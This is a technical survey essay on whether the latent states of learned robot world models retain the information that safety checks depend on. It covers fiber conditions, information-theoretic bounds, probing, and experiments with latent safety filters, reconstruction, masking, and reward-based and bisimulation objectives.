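# Whether learned latent representations retain the information safety predicates depend on

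## What it means for a latent state to determine a safety property

A world model is a learned model that predicts how the world will change under an agent's actions, so that a robot can compare possible actions before it takes one. Many world models make these predictions in a compressed form. A neural network called an encoder turns a camera image, or a short history of images and other sensor readings, into a latent state, or latent, which is a vector of numbers much smaller than the image. A second network predicts the next latent from the current one and an action. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces this design to PlaNet, which planned directly from pixels, and to the Dreamer systems, which learned behavior from trajectories simulated entirely in the latent space. Predicting in this smaller space takes less computation, but nobody can tell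 by looking at the numbers what information the encoder has kept.

A safety predicate is a yes-or-no property of the true state of the world, or of what follows from it. "The robot is touching a wall" is one, and "the wax in the pan is hotter than 72°C" is another. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, describe how engineers now check such properties inside a world model. A classifier reads the latent and returns a number, negative for unsafe and positive for safe. A latent safety filter uses these numbers to let a proposed action pass or to replace it with a backup action. The verdict therefore sits at the end of a chain:

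true state x → observation o = g(x) → latent z = E(o) → verdict r(z)

Here g stands for the sensors, E for the encoder and r for the safety check, and Φ(x) = E(g(x)) combines the first two steps. When the encoder takes a history of observations, x stands for the corresponding sequence of true states. The check receives only Φ(x), so its accuracy is limited by the information about x that Φ(x) retains.

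### Fibers

The fiber over a latent value z is the set of all true states x that the encoder Φ maps to z. Every true state lies on exactly one fiber, so the fibers divide the state space into groups of states that the encoder maps to the same latent value. If a robot's latent keeps only its position, each fiber contains every state with the robot at a given position, whatever its speed, its battery level or the condition of the floor ahead.

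A latent determines a safety predicate if the predicate is constant on each fiber. This holds exactly when some check r on the latent is always right. If the predicate is constant on each fiber, let r(z) be its value on the fiber over z. Conversely, if r is always right, any two states on the same fiber get the same verdict from r, so the predicate must have the same value at both.

If a safe state x and an unsafe state x′ have the same latent state, Φ(x) = Φ(x′) = z, then no check that uses only z can classify both correctly, because it gives the same result for both.

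- r(Φ(x)) = r(z) = r(Φ(x′)), so r gives both states the same verdict.
- One of them is safe and the other is not, so r is wrong about at least one.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, prove this for filters that also take the proposed action as an input. The argument holds for any r, so a larger network or a better threshold does not change the result. Randomizing does not help either, because a check that returns "safe" with probability q on this fiber errs on x with probability 1 − q and on x′ with probability q, and these add up to one.

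Determining a safety predicate usually takes much less information than identifying the full state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call a world model "faithful" only if its state-to-latent map is injective, so that no two states share a latent. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, give an example with two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and an encoder that keeps only x₁. The fibers, or sets of states that share a latent, are vertical lines. If a state is safe when 1 − x₁ is at least zero, safety is constant along each line, so the latent determines it. If the rule is instead that 1 − x₁ − ℓx₂ must be at least zero, for some positive ℓ, a line can contain both safe and unsafe states, and the latent no longer determines safety. Mootz et al. define the fiber defect as the most that true safety can drop from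 a reference state to another state on the same fiber. They count only states that the system can reach, which seems right because an unsafe state that never occurs does no harm by sharing a latent with a safe one.

A latent state can be good enough only for a particular safety predicate, not for safety in general. Wang and colleagues similarly note that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable that a safe choice depends on.

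### Sensor loss and encoder loss

The encoder receives only the observation, so two true states that produce the same observation also produce the same latent. Every fiber of the whole map Φ is therefore a union of fibers of the sensor map g. A safe and an unsafe state can lie on the same fiber of Φ either because they produce the same observation (sensor loss) or because the encoder maps their different observations to the same latent (encoder loss).

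Retraining the encoder, or adding another one alongside it, can recover information that the first encoder dropped. If the information was never in the observation, training cannot recover it, and the system needs another sensor or a longer history.

What a latent can retain depends partly on how much history the observation includes, which is a design choice. Velocity is the usual example, since one still image does not show it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained world models on images of CartPole, a simulated cart that has to swing a pole upright and balance it, and tried to recover the cart's and the pole's velocities from the latent. They measured the error relative to a control with shuffled targets, so 100% means no better than chance. With three frames of input, two kinds of model (TD-MPC2 and LeWM) had velocity errors of 10 to 11%. With a single frame, the error rose to about 130%.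 When they supplied the true velocities directly, it fell below 2%.

With a single frame, the loss of motion information comes from the sensors. Three frames contain information about motion, but it is harder to tell how much of the remaining error comes from the encoder, because small images also limit how precisely any method could measure the motion.

### Now and later

A latent can determine a predicate about the present without determining one about the future. Suppose a robot is one meter from a wall, moving toward it, and can brake at 2 m/s². At 1 m/s it needs 0.25 m to stop, but at 3 m/s it needs 2.25 m, so a collision is already unavoidable. A latent that keeps position and drops speed determines whether the robot is touching the wall, but not whether it will hit the wall, because the two states have the same latent value.

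*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) distinguishes two sets of states from control theory: the failure set, where failure has already happened, and the backward reachable tube, where it has become inevitable. A safety filter needs to recognize the tube, because once the robot is in the failure set, the filter can no longer prevent the failure. A plan can avoid the failure set and still end in the tube. For example, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes plans that end in a collision-free state from which the robot can no longer brake or steer away in time. In a static environment, the simplest fix for a robot that can stay stopped is to require every plan to end collision-free and at zero speed. But a check that reads only the latent can enforce that rule only if the latent determines speed.

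A predicate about the future must also specify what the robot does in the meantime. "Failure is inevitable" means that no available control avoids it. "This action is unsafe" may mean that failure follows if the robot takes the action and then switches to its backup policy, which is the definition Mootz, Amani and Akhavian use for their labels. Once the robot's behavior is specified, and if the dynamics are deterministic, the predicate is again a yes-or-no property of the true state and the fiber condition applies unchanged. If the dynamics are stochastic, even the true state may not determine the outcome, and the predicate has to become something like "the probability of failure is above 1%".

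### Entropy, mutual information and a wet corridor

The fiber condition is all-or-nothing. Information theory gives a graded version. Let L be the safety label and p the probability that it is "unsafe". The entropy of L, in bits, measures how uncertain the label is before anyone looks at the latent:

H(L) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 bit when p is one half, and 0 when the label is certain. *Convexity and related notions*, an MIT lecture, has the general formula for more than two outcomes. The conditional entropy H(L|Z) is the uncertainty that remains once the latent Z is known, averaged over its values. Mutual information is the difference:

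I(L;Z) = H(L) − H(L|Z)

The remaining uncertainty is zero exactly when every latent value that occurs corresponds to a single label. This is the fiber condition, except that states of probability zero are excluded.

Processing cannot add information. In symbols, I(L;Z) ≤ I(L;O), where O is the observation. Venkataramanan (2015), in *Channel Coding Converse*, states this data-processing inequality for any chain in which each step depends only on the one before it. The reason is short. Once the observation is known, the latent adds nothing about the label, so observation and latent together carry I(L;O). The latent alone cannot carry more than the pair. It follows that the uncertainty left at the end of the chain splits into two parts, neither of them negative:

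H(L|Z) = H(L|O) + [H(L|Z) − H(L|O)]

H(L|O) is the sensor loss in bits, and the bracket is the encoder loss.

A robot is crossing a corridor of four cells. The third cell is wet with probability 0.1, and entering it while it is wet is a violation. The robot is in the second cell, and the latent keeps only its position. Two true states therefore share the same latent, one where the floor ahead is dry and the next step is harmless, and one where it is wet and the next step is a violation. The entropy of the safety label for that step is 0.1 × 3.322 + 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.469 bits. Because position is the same in both states, knowing the latent leaves all 0.469 bits of uncertainty. The mutual information between the latent and the label is zero, even though a classifier that always predicts "safe" is 90% accurate.

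Accuracy is 90% whether the encoder or the sensor loses the information. If the robot's camera shows the puddle, the whole 0.469 bits is encoder loss. If the camera points straight down at cell two, it is all sensor loss, and a new encoder would not reduce it.

Accuracy can also stay the same when the latent improves. Suppose the robot gets a moisture sensor that is correct 90% of the time on both wet and dry floors, and the latent retains its reading. The sensor reads "wet" on 18% of crossings, and the floor is wet on half of those. When it reads "dry", the chance of a wet floor is 1.2%. The remaining uncertainty is 0.258 bits, so the latent now carries 0.211 bits, about 45% of the total. The best possible accuracy is still 90%, but a robot that stops at every "wet" reading now enters a wet cell on 1% of crossings instead of 10%, while stopping needlessly on 9%.

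Averaging over more situations hides the problem further. Each crossing has three steps, and only the step out of cell two can be a violation, so "always safe" is right 29 times in 30, or 96.7% of the time. For a yes-or-no label, Fano's inequality, as given in lecture notes from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC), guarantees only that a predictor with error rate e leaves no more uncertainty than the entropy of a coin with bias e. At 10% error that limit is 0.469 bits, and the robot in cell two reaches it. For a hazard that occurs once in a hundred steps, "always safe" is 99% accurate but removes none of the uncertainty.

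A robot can sometimes act safely despite a mixed fiber, because it has to choose an action rather than a label. Stopping in cell two is acceptable whether or not the floor ahead is wet, but a robot that always stops there never crosses. Conflicts are harder to spot when there are more than two actions. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (Li and Shen, 2026), which studies controllers for language models, gives an example with three states and three responses: ask for clarification, decline, or assist. Each state rules out a different response, so any two states share an acceptable response but no response suits all three. Even the best random mixture leaves some state with a one-in-three chance of the wrong response. Comparing the states two at a time would not reveal this conflict. Pairwise comparison is enough for a single yes-or-no predicate,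 because a mixed fiber always contains a safe state and an unsafe one.

### What probes show

In practice nobody can list the fibers of a neural network, so researchers train probes. A probe is a small model trained on a frozen latent to test whether some quantity can be read from it. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the latent's numbers, while a nonlinear probe adds one or more hidden layers.

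A linear probe can fail to recover information that a representation contains. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, then probed it for the color of the disc on each square. Linear probes never got below 20% error, while nonlinear probes got down to 1.7%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) probed the same network. Its linear probes reached only about 75% accuracy when classifying squares as black, white or empty, but passed 99% when classifying them as mine, yours or empty from the point of view of the player to move. Black is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a weighted sum that reads off one labeling cannot in general produce the other.

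Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider deliberately produced the same pattern by passing CartPole's true state through an invertible nonlinear map, which loses no information. Linear decoding was poor, while nonlinear decoding stayed perfect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists two possible explanations for low probe accuracy: the information is absent, or the probe is not expressive enough.

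Li and Shen add imperfect fitting as a third possible cause. They split a controller's loss above the best achievable with full knowledge of the state into three parts: an information gap, the loss added by restricting the controller to a family of simple rules, and the error of the fitted rule within that family. Better classifiers can shrink only the last two. The information gap can be computed exactly when the latent takes finitely many values. In SmolLM2, a small language model, Li and Shen found that even the best controller limited to two on/off features had a gap of 0.0345 to 0.1166 on a loss scale from 0 to 1, including when it also received the text of the policy it was meant to follow.

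Information can also be present but impossible for any realistic reader to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with intercepted encrypted messages in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. In Shannon's sense, the messages carry a great deal of information about the sender's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt them, but a reader with limited computation gets almost nothing. The paper defines a kind of information relative to a chosen family of predictors. Processing such as decryption can add information by that measure, even though the data-processing inequality still holds for mutual information. So a latent can determine a predicate in the strict sense even if every classifier an engineer could feasibly train on it fails.

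Successful probes need to be interpreted just as carefully. Kim and colleagues trained linear probes to tell whether wax in a pan had overheated. With ordinary color images, the probe was 87.0% accurate, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe cases, was only 62.6%. The estimated mutual information was 22% of the label's entropy. With an infrared camera, the same kind of probe reached 96.9% accuracy and 80% of the entropy. The information estimate is a lower bound that depends on the probe, so given the Othello result, we can't conclude from the 22% alone that the color images lack the rest. The infrared result makes that conclusion more plausible. However, the evaluation set contained only four of the 40 recorded trajectories.

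Strong probes can memorize labels. *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review by Belinkov (2021), describes control tasks that test how well a probe learns random labels. Nonlinear probes often do well on these, so some of their accuracy on the real labels may come from the probe and not from the latent. Simpler probes reduce this risk but are more likely to miss information that the latent contains. Belinkov cites researchers who recommend the most complex probe available and others who recommend linear ones. He also points out that a probe does not show whether the original network uses the information the probe finds.

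Held-out data can reveal memorization, but it can't test the fiber condition directly, because a continuous latent almost never repeats. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian observe that a neural encoder gives every logged image its own latent value, so no two recorded transitions lie on the same fiber. The log therefore can't contain a fiber with both safe and unsafe transitions, even where the two kinds are very close together. They instead group nearby latents and actions into cells and measure the overlap, which is the share of safe transitions that land in the same cell as an unsafe one. This measure depends on the size of the cells and on which hazards the log includes.

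## Not spilling a bag of sweets

Engineers can write many collision rules as formulas, for example that the distance between a robot and a wall must stay above zero. Nobody has such a formula for keeping sweets in an open bag, because the outcome depends on how the plastic folds and how the contents slide. But a person can easily see a spill and label the recorded images that show one. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) builds a latent safety filter from such labels. The paper reports tests on a simulated car, a simulated robot arm and a real arm holding an open bag of Skittles.

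### From labels to a backup action

For the two simulated tests, they trained the world model with a reconstruction objective, in which a decoder network rebuilds the camera image from the latent and training reduces the difference between the rebuilt and real images. For the real arm, they used DINO-WM, a world model that takes its latents from DINOv2, an image encoder pre-trained on a large image collection. DINO-WM learns to predict the next DINOv2 latent and has no pixel loss. The Skittles trial is therefore evidence about latent safety filters in general, but only the simulated tests provide evidence about reconstruction.

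The failure classifier ℓ is a small network. Its training loss is max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) for a latent z labeled safe and max(0, δ + ℓ(z)) for one labeled unsafe, so the loss reaches zero once safe latents score above δ and unsafe ones below −δ. In simulation, Nakamura and colleagues trained the classifier together with the world model. For the real arm, they trained it afterwards on a frozen latent. Safety labels can influence what the encoder keeps only while the encoder is still training. Mootz and colleagues describe a separate encoder that learns from the safety labels alone and runs beside an unchanged world model.

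The classifier covers only the failure set. To find the backward reachable tube, from which a spill is unavoidable, the filter needs a safety value V:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(z′) }

z′ is the latent that the world model predicts after action a. V(z) is the lowest classifier score the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible from now on. Suppose the classifier score ℓ is 1 for a bag lying on the table, 0.5 for a bag that someone has just jerked up by its closed end, and −1 for sweets on the table. If every action after the jerk ends in a spill, the jerked bag has a value of min(0.5, −1) = −1, even though nothing has fallen out yet. The bag on the table has a value of 1, because the robot can leave it there.

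A table of V over latents with hundreds of numbers (544 in the car test) would be too large to compute, so Nakamura and colleagues approximated V by reinforcement learning on trajectories simulated inside the world model. In the car test, they started each trajectory from an encoded real observation and stopped it after 25 steps so the simulated latents would not drift far from the data. At run time, the filter predicts the latent that follows the proposed action. If that latent's value is above a threshold (0.3 on the real arm), the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the backup action, the one with the highest value.

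This switch is abrupt. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to the classifier, whose scores saturate and make V jump. Smoothing the scores, and training V on the task policy's actions as well as the backup policy's, allowed gentler corrections and achieved twice the success rate of switching filters. The original design also fixes the failure set at training time. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify the failure at run time with an image of it.

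### A car, two red blocks and a bag of Skittles

The simulated car drives at a constant 1 m/s and can steer left, straight or right around a circular obstacle. Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model on camera images and the car's heading from 2,000 trajectories with random steering. Because the true state has only three variables, they could compute the correct safety value on a grid. They used it to evaluate two learned filters, one that received the latent state and one that received the true state. The F1 score, which combines missed and false detections and has a maximum of 1, was 0.984 for the latent filter and 0.987 for the true-state filter. The latent filter wrongly classified 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe, while the true-state filter wrongly classified 1.1% as safe and 0.8% as unsafe. From 250 starting states where a collision was avoidable, the latent filter's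 backup policy kept the car safe in 240, and the true-state filter's in 246.

This was a favorable test for a latent. The obstacle never moved and the speed never changed, so position and heading determined whether a collision was avoidable. The model received the heading directly, so it only had to extract position from the image. Position is also usually the quantity that latents retain best. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider decoded positions with 0 to 7% error in most of their conditions, and velocities with 3 to 22%.

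In the second test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling either, though it was allowed to touch and tilt them. The base policy, trained with a penalty for toppling, toppled a block in 36% of 50 trials. The filter cut this to 20% and raised safe successes from 64% to 80%. A rival filter that used the same world model and classifier but estimated the risk of failure toppled blocks in 28% of trials. A stricter threshold lowered this to 22%, but left the task unfinished in 70% of trials. In one recorded failure, the classifier flagged only the last image, at step 28, while the learned value V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. The filter's remaining failures could come from the latent, the predictions or the learned value, and success rates alone can't separate these causes.

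For the bag of Skittles, the team collected 1,300 trajectories: 1,000 of random motion, 150 lifts without a spill and 150 with one. They labeled the visible spills by hand. They deliberately trained a bad lifting policy on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was sealed from the inside. Without the filter, this policy spilled in 11 of 15 lifts and often lost about 85% of the sweets. With the filter, it spilled in four, losing only one sweet in three of those lifts. With so few lifts the exact rates are uncertain, but a gap this wide would arise by chance less than 3% of the time. A well-trained policy dropped one sweet in 15 lifts both with and without the filter, so the filter did not make it worse.

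The filter had trained only with red Skittles bags on a wooden table, but it also prevented spills with green and purple bags and on a black tablecloth. It failed on bags of Classic and Peanut M&Ms, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 gives similar-looking bags similar latents, but the transition model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves.

### What reconstruction guarantees

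This assumes that the sensors can detect the failure and that the latent retains the information about it. Sensors can detect Skittles on a table, but Kim and colleagues question whether they can detect hazards such as overheated wax. There is a strong argument for using reconstruction to make the latent retain what the sensors detect. If a decoder rebuilds every observation exactly, two different observations cannot share a latent, because the decoder would return the same image for both. The encoder loss is then zero for every safety predicate, including ones nobody thought of during training.

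Real decoders are not exact, and the pixel loss weights an error by the area it covers. A 2 by 2 object in a 64 by 64 image fills 4 of 4,096 pixels, about 0.1%. Suppose the object is white on black, with brightness from 0 to 1, and appears at the same place in half of the images. If the latent drops it, the decoder minimizes the loss by painting those four pixels mid-gray. The squared error is then 4 × 0.25 = 1 per image, or 0.00024 per pixel, the same as if every pixel were off by 1.6% of the brightness range. If the object appears in only one image in a hundred, dropping it adds about as much loss as a 0.3% error in every pixel. A low reconstruction loss is therefore very weak evidence that the latent retains a small, rare hazard.

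The Dreamer models also have a loss term that penalizes the latent for carrying more than a small amount of information the model could not have predicted from the previous step. Past that amount, a detail stays in the latent only if it lowers the other losses by more than the penalty it adds.

### Small objects and attempts to keep them

*R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) tests this problem with a benchmark that shrinks the important objects in five simulated control tasks. The ball in a ball-and-cup task is a twelfth of its usual size, and the CartPole pole is a twentieth of its usual width. The paper's method has no decoder. It trains each number in the latent to match the corresponding number in an embedding of the image, and keeps different numbers uncorrelated so that the latent does not store the same information twice. The method clearly beat DreamerV3, which reconstructs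 images, on the small-object tasks and scored about the same on the standard ones. Random image shifts, which are common in training without a decoder, made it worse on the small objects, probably because they blur exact positions. These results are task scores, not probes, so they are only indirect evidence that the latent kept the object. *Contrastive World Models* (Li, 2026) also has no decoder and trains the latent to be informative about local features of future images, so far in small-scale experiments.

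Other researchers keep the decoder but choose which pixels count toward reconstruction. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026), in *STARWM*, tested whether this is necessary using a colored shape placed at a random position on a random video frame at every step. Probes on DreamerV3's latent recovered the shape's position almost perfectly, although position was noise in this task. After 15 simulated steps, the probes could no longer identify the shape. Safety filters evaluate predicted latents, so information about a hazard has to survive prediction as well as encoding.

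STARWM learns an attention map that selects image regions, and only the content of those regions enters the latent dynamics. An inverse dynamics loss trains the map to select regions from which the model can recover the agent's actions, and a second signal favors content that stays similar from one frame to the next. Neither signal reliably picks out an object that the agent does not move. When Zhang and colleagues added a stationary object, probes recovered its position with an R² of 0.80 (1 is perfect) against random backgrounds. Against a continuous video, which also stays similar from frame to frame, R² fell to 0.13. Adding reward prediction fixed a similar failure in a reaching task, raising the score from 391 to 789. This fix may not work for hazards, because the target in that task earns reward and a hazard often doesn't.

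*TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) masks the image before encoding it and reconstructs only what the mask lets through. Its average score over six tasks was 490 with distracting backgrounds, against 397 for DreamerV3, but 708 against 777 with clean ones. On a running cheetah, the mask concentrated on the legs and suppressed the torso and the static scenery. That makes sense for recovering actions but would be a bad way to find an obstacle. The mask is also coarse, with cells of 8 by 8 pixels, so a 2 by 2 object fills a sixteenth of one cell. Zhang and colleagues report that their own 8 by 8 grid can be too coarse for tiny objects.

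In *Segment to Focus* (2026), a model trained with a loss on only chosen pixels reconstructed the agent sharply, while the rest of the image collapsed into a blurry texture. Masking can therefore protect a small hazard if the mask includes it, but this requires knowing that the hazard belongs there. Full reconstruction does not require that knowledge, but it gives small objects little weight.

### Borrowed encoders

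An encoder pre-trained on millions of images may already represent what a filter needs. Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this with five pre-trained encoders in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*. They either froze each one or fine-tuned it, letting the safety training adjust it. For comparison, they trained one new encoder together with a world model and another on the safety objective alone.

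The table gives some of their results in three simulated tasks: a humanoid that must place an apple in a bowl without its hand touching the bowl, a car among obstacles, and CarGoal, in which a vehicle drives to a goal past hazards. The first three number columns give the average number of failure states per episode, over 50 episodes. The last gives the share of CarGoal episodes that reached the goal. DINOv2 appears twice, once with a single summary vector per image and once with the vectors for all image patches.

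| Encoder | Humanoid | Car | CarGoal | CarGoal goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4.98 | 8.18 | 61.06 | 100% |
| DINOv2 summary, frozen | 1.28 | 4.96 | 48.62 | 44% |
| DINOv2 summary, fine-tuned | 0.42 | 0.60 | 30.68 | 26% |
| DINOv2 patches, frozen | 3.52 | 9.80 | 57.70 | 20% |
| DINOv2 patches, fine-tuned | 4.62 | 2.58 | 35.78 | 26% |
| New, trained with world model, then frozen | 3.82 | 4.66 | 48.26 | 32% |
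| New, trained on safety alone | 2.82 | 5.96 | 36.04 | 28% |

Frozen pre-trained encoders had no general advantage over new ones, and with the frozen patch vectors the car had more failures than with no filter at all. Fine-tuning reduced failures in 16 of 18 comparisons. Part of the reduction in CarGoal came from caution, because with five of the six fine-tuned filters the car reached the goal less often than with their frozen versions. Fine-tuning also changes the latent, so the world model's predictions no longer match it, and the filter has to score the proposed action without predicting its result.

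Fine-tuning may have helped by making the safety value easier to learn, rather than by restoring information that the frozen encoder had lost. The patch vectors contain more than 75,000 numbers per observation, and Tabbara and colleagues suspect that this size makes the safety value hard to learn. Failure classifiers using this latent scored among the best, but the filters built on it never had the fewest failures. Classification is also easier because it does not require looking ahead.

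### Unfamiliar danger that looks safe

A filter also depends on latents that the world model predicts, and errors in these can make an unsafe state look safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with the simulated car. The training data contained no trajectory that entered a particular hazardous rectangle. When the world model simulated a drive into it, the predicted car jumped to a safe place. The model had only produced latents of familiar scenes, so it represented the unfamiliar failure with the latent of a familiar safe state, which gave a high safety value.

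Checking whether the predicted latent looks unusual does not solve this, because the latent looks normal. Seo and colleagues tried this check in a version of the car task where every training trajectory was safe, and the resulting filter recognized only 56% of the unsafe states. Checking the latent together with the action that led to it raised this to 87%, since a familiar latent can follow from an unfamiliar action.

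Their own method reached 95%, while still passing 93% of the safe states. It trains several networks to predict the next latent and measures how much they disagree. The measure is the entropy of their combined prediction minus the average entropy of the individual ones. If all the networks predict the same wide spread of outcomes, the difference is zero, because the situation is random but familiar. If each is confident and they contradict one another, the difference is large, which suggests that the training data did not cover the case. Conformal calibration on held-out trajectories sets the threshold ε for this uncertainty u. The classifier score in the formula for V then becomes

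min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

with κ a positive constant. Any step with u above ε now counts as a failure, and the backup policy learns to steer away from unfamiliar situations as well as from known hazards.

In a simulated task where an arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three, the unfiltered policy failed in 41% of 1,000 trials. The earlier latent filter reduced this to 30% and the new one to 20%. The new filter intervened in about 38% of steps, compared with 7% for the earlier one, and left 8% of trials unfinished, compared with 1%. It also lowered the failure rate on a real arm playing Jenga when the team replayed 50 recorded motions that had toppled the tower. Seo and colleagues caution that a prediction can be wrong even when the networks agree.

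Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, produced that case by adding a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The disagreement score stayed low up to the collision. This can happen if slippery and normal floor lie on the same fiber, because the score depends only on the latent and the action. Their filter instead compares each predicted latent with the one the encoder computes from the next image. It uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, then takes the lowest safety value within it.

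This filter rescued many of the runs that would have failed in 480 runs on a real arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the world model received delayed images, the best earlier filter rescued only half as many as this one. But the filter can react only after a prediction has gone wrong, and only if the error shows up in the latent. If the encoder drops the feature that has changed, the predicted and observed latents can still agree.

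## A hazard the reward ignores

Reconstruction weights a hazard by the number of pixels it covers, and masking protects it only if someone knows to include it. An alternative is to train the latent to keep the information the task requires. In reinforcement learning, the task is expressed as a reward, a number the agent receives after each step. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there under that policy, with later rewards counting for less. At a discount of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it comes with the next step, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 the step after that. A latent with enough information to predict rewards and values can support good decisions even if no decoder could rebuild the image from it.

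### Keeping what predicts reward

Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, analyzed a latent model with two losses, neither of which involves rebuilding the image. The reward loss is the error in the reward that the model predicts from the latent and the action. The transition loss is the distance between the latent that the model predicts for the next step and the latent that the encoder computes once the step has happened. Let L_R and L_P be the largest values of these losses over all states and actions, γ the discount, and K a limit on how quickly the model's values change as the latent changes. If two states share a latent, then for any policy that reads only the latent and respects K, their true values differ by at most

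2(L_R + γ K L_P) / (1 − γ)

When both losses are zero, the bound is also zero, so two states with different values can never share a latent, but the encoder may drop any other information. In the video game Asteroids, for example, asteroid colors vary at random without affecting play, so frames that differ only in those colors may share a latent. The bound grows quickly with the losses, however, and is 0.38 when γ = 0.9, K = 1 and both losses are 0.01.

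Nobody can measure the worst-case loss over every state of a large task, so Gelada and colleagues also prove a version of the guarantee that uses losses averaged over the states the policy visits. This version multiplies (L_R + γ K L_P) / (1 − γ) by 1/p + 1/p′, where p and p′ are the shares of time the policy spends in the two states. If the policy spends one step in a thousand in one of them, the factor is more than 1,000. The guarantee is therefore weakest for states the policy rarely visits, which include most hazards if the policy is competent.

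*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies a similar idea to whole models. A planner uses a model to make Bellman updates, which replace a state's value with the expected sum of the next reward and γ times the next state's value. The paper calls two models equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they produce the same updates for every policy and function in the set. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) reports that models trained to this standard can outperform conventionally trained ones of the same capacity, because they can ignore what is unrelated to the task.

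How much the models can disregard depends on the sets of policies and functions. *Deciding What to Model* (2022) explains that if the sets contain all policies and all functions, only the true model qualifies, and that more models qualify as the sets shrink. A safety filter adds another function, the safety value V. A model trained only for reward may give incorrect updates for V, even if it is equivalent to the true model for every function in its training set. By the principle's own standard, an engineer who plans to add a filter should include V in the set of functions from the start.

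*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this approach from DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero to TD-MPC2, one of the models in the CartPole velocity test. In *TD-MPC2*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) add up the errors in the predicted next latent, reward and value. They argue that predicting raw images far ahead is difficult and does not necessarily improve control. With a single set of training settings, their method outperformed earlier ones across 104 simulated control tasks, and one model with 317 million parameters learned 80 tasks.

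The next-latent error is a form of self-prediction, and the reward and value errors help keep the latent from collapsing to a constant. The next-latent error does little to preserve information about a hazard, because a feature missing from both the predicted and the encoded latent causes no mismatch. Training on 80 tasks may help, because less information can be discarded when the latent must support predictions of 80 reward functions instead of one. This helps only with hazards that affect the reward in at least one of the tasks.

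### A distance between states

Bisimulation states the same idea as a relation between states. Two states are equivalent if every action gives them the same reward and the same probability of reaching each group of equivalent states. This rule is all-or-nothing, so a tiny difference in reward separates two states as completely as a large one. A bisimulation metric replaces the rule with a distance. For a fixed policy, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, write it as

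d(x, y) = c_R |r(x) − r(y)| + c_T W(P(x), P(y))

Here r(x) is the expected reward of the next step from state x, P(x) is the distribution of the next state, and c_R and c_T are weights. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance between the next states of x and those of y over all ways of pairing them. If both next states are certain, W is the distance between them. W measures distances between next states with d, so the definition of d is circular, but under standard conditions it has a unique solution when c_T is below 1.

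With c_R = 1 and c_T = γ, the values of two states under the policy differ by at most d. Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), the method that Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong set out to improve, trains an encoder so that the distance between two latents matches d, using the model's predicted next states in place of the true ones.

An older version of the metric takes the largest difference over all actions, so it does not depend on a policy. *MICo* (Castro, Kastner and colleagues, 2021) points out that this version bounds differences in value only for the best policy, and gives an example in which another policy's values differ by more than the distance. The computation it needs in practice also grows with the fifth power of the number of states. The paper's alternative uses a fixed policy and learns from sampled steps. A safety filter's backup policy is usually not the one that earns the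 most reward, so a bound that holds only for the reward-seeking policy does not cover it.

### Leaves on the trees

The best argument for discarding information is that most of an image is irrelevant to the task. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car, which has to model the road, the signals and other vehicles but not the leaves on nearby trees. A reconstruction objective rewards a model for reproducing the leaves as faithfully as the traffic lights, so a model with limited capacity may drive worse.

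VIBES replaces reconstruction in Dreamer with two requirements. The latent must predict the reward, and it must predict the next latent as accurately as a second network that sees the entire history. If the second network does better, the latent has lost useful information, and training pushes the encoder to restore it. On a benchmark that adds strong visual distractions to standard control tasks, VIBES had the highest average score and significantly outperformed earlier methods. On robot manipulation against photographed indoor scenes, it did about as well as a version of DreamerV3 with more than three times as many learned parameters. It needed no image augmentation, and it also worked on a simulated 100-link swimmer with no images.

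This is good evidence that a latent can ignore distractions and still support control. But the second network predicts the next latent, not the next image. If no latent records whether the floor is wet, and wetness affects neither motion nor reward, seeing the puddle doesn't help the second network predict. Freed and colleagues also note that their theory does not imply that the latent drops distractors, since a latent that kept the whole history would satisfy both requirements. The pressure to forget comes from the noise they add to limit the latent's capacity, and it applies to puddles as well as leaves.

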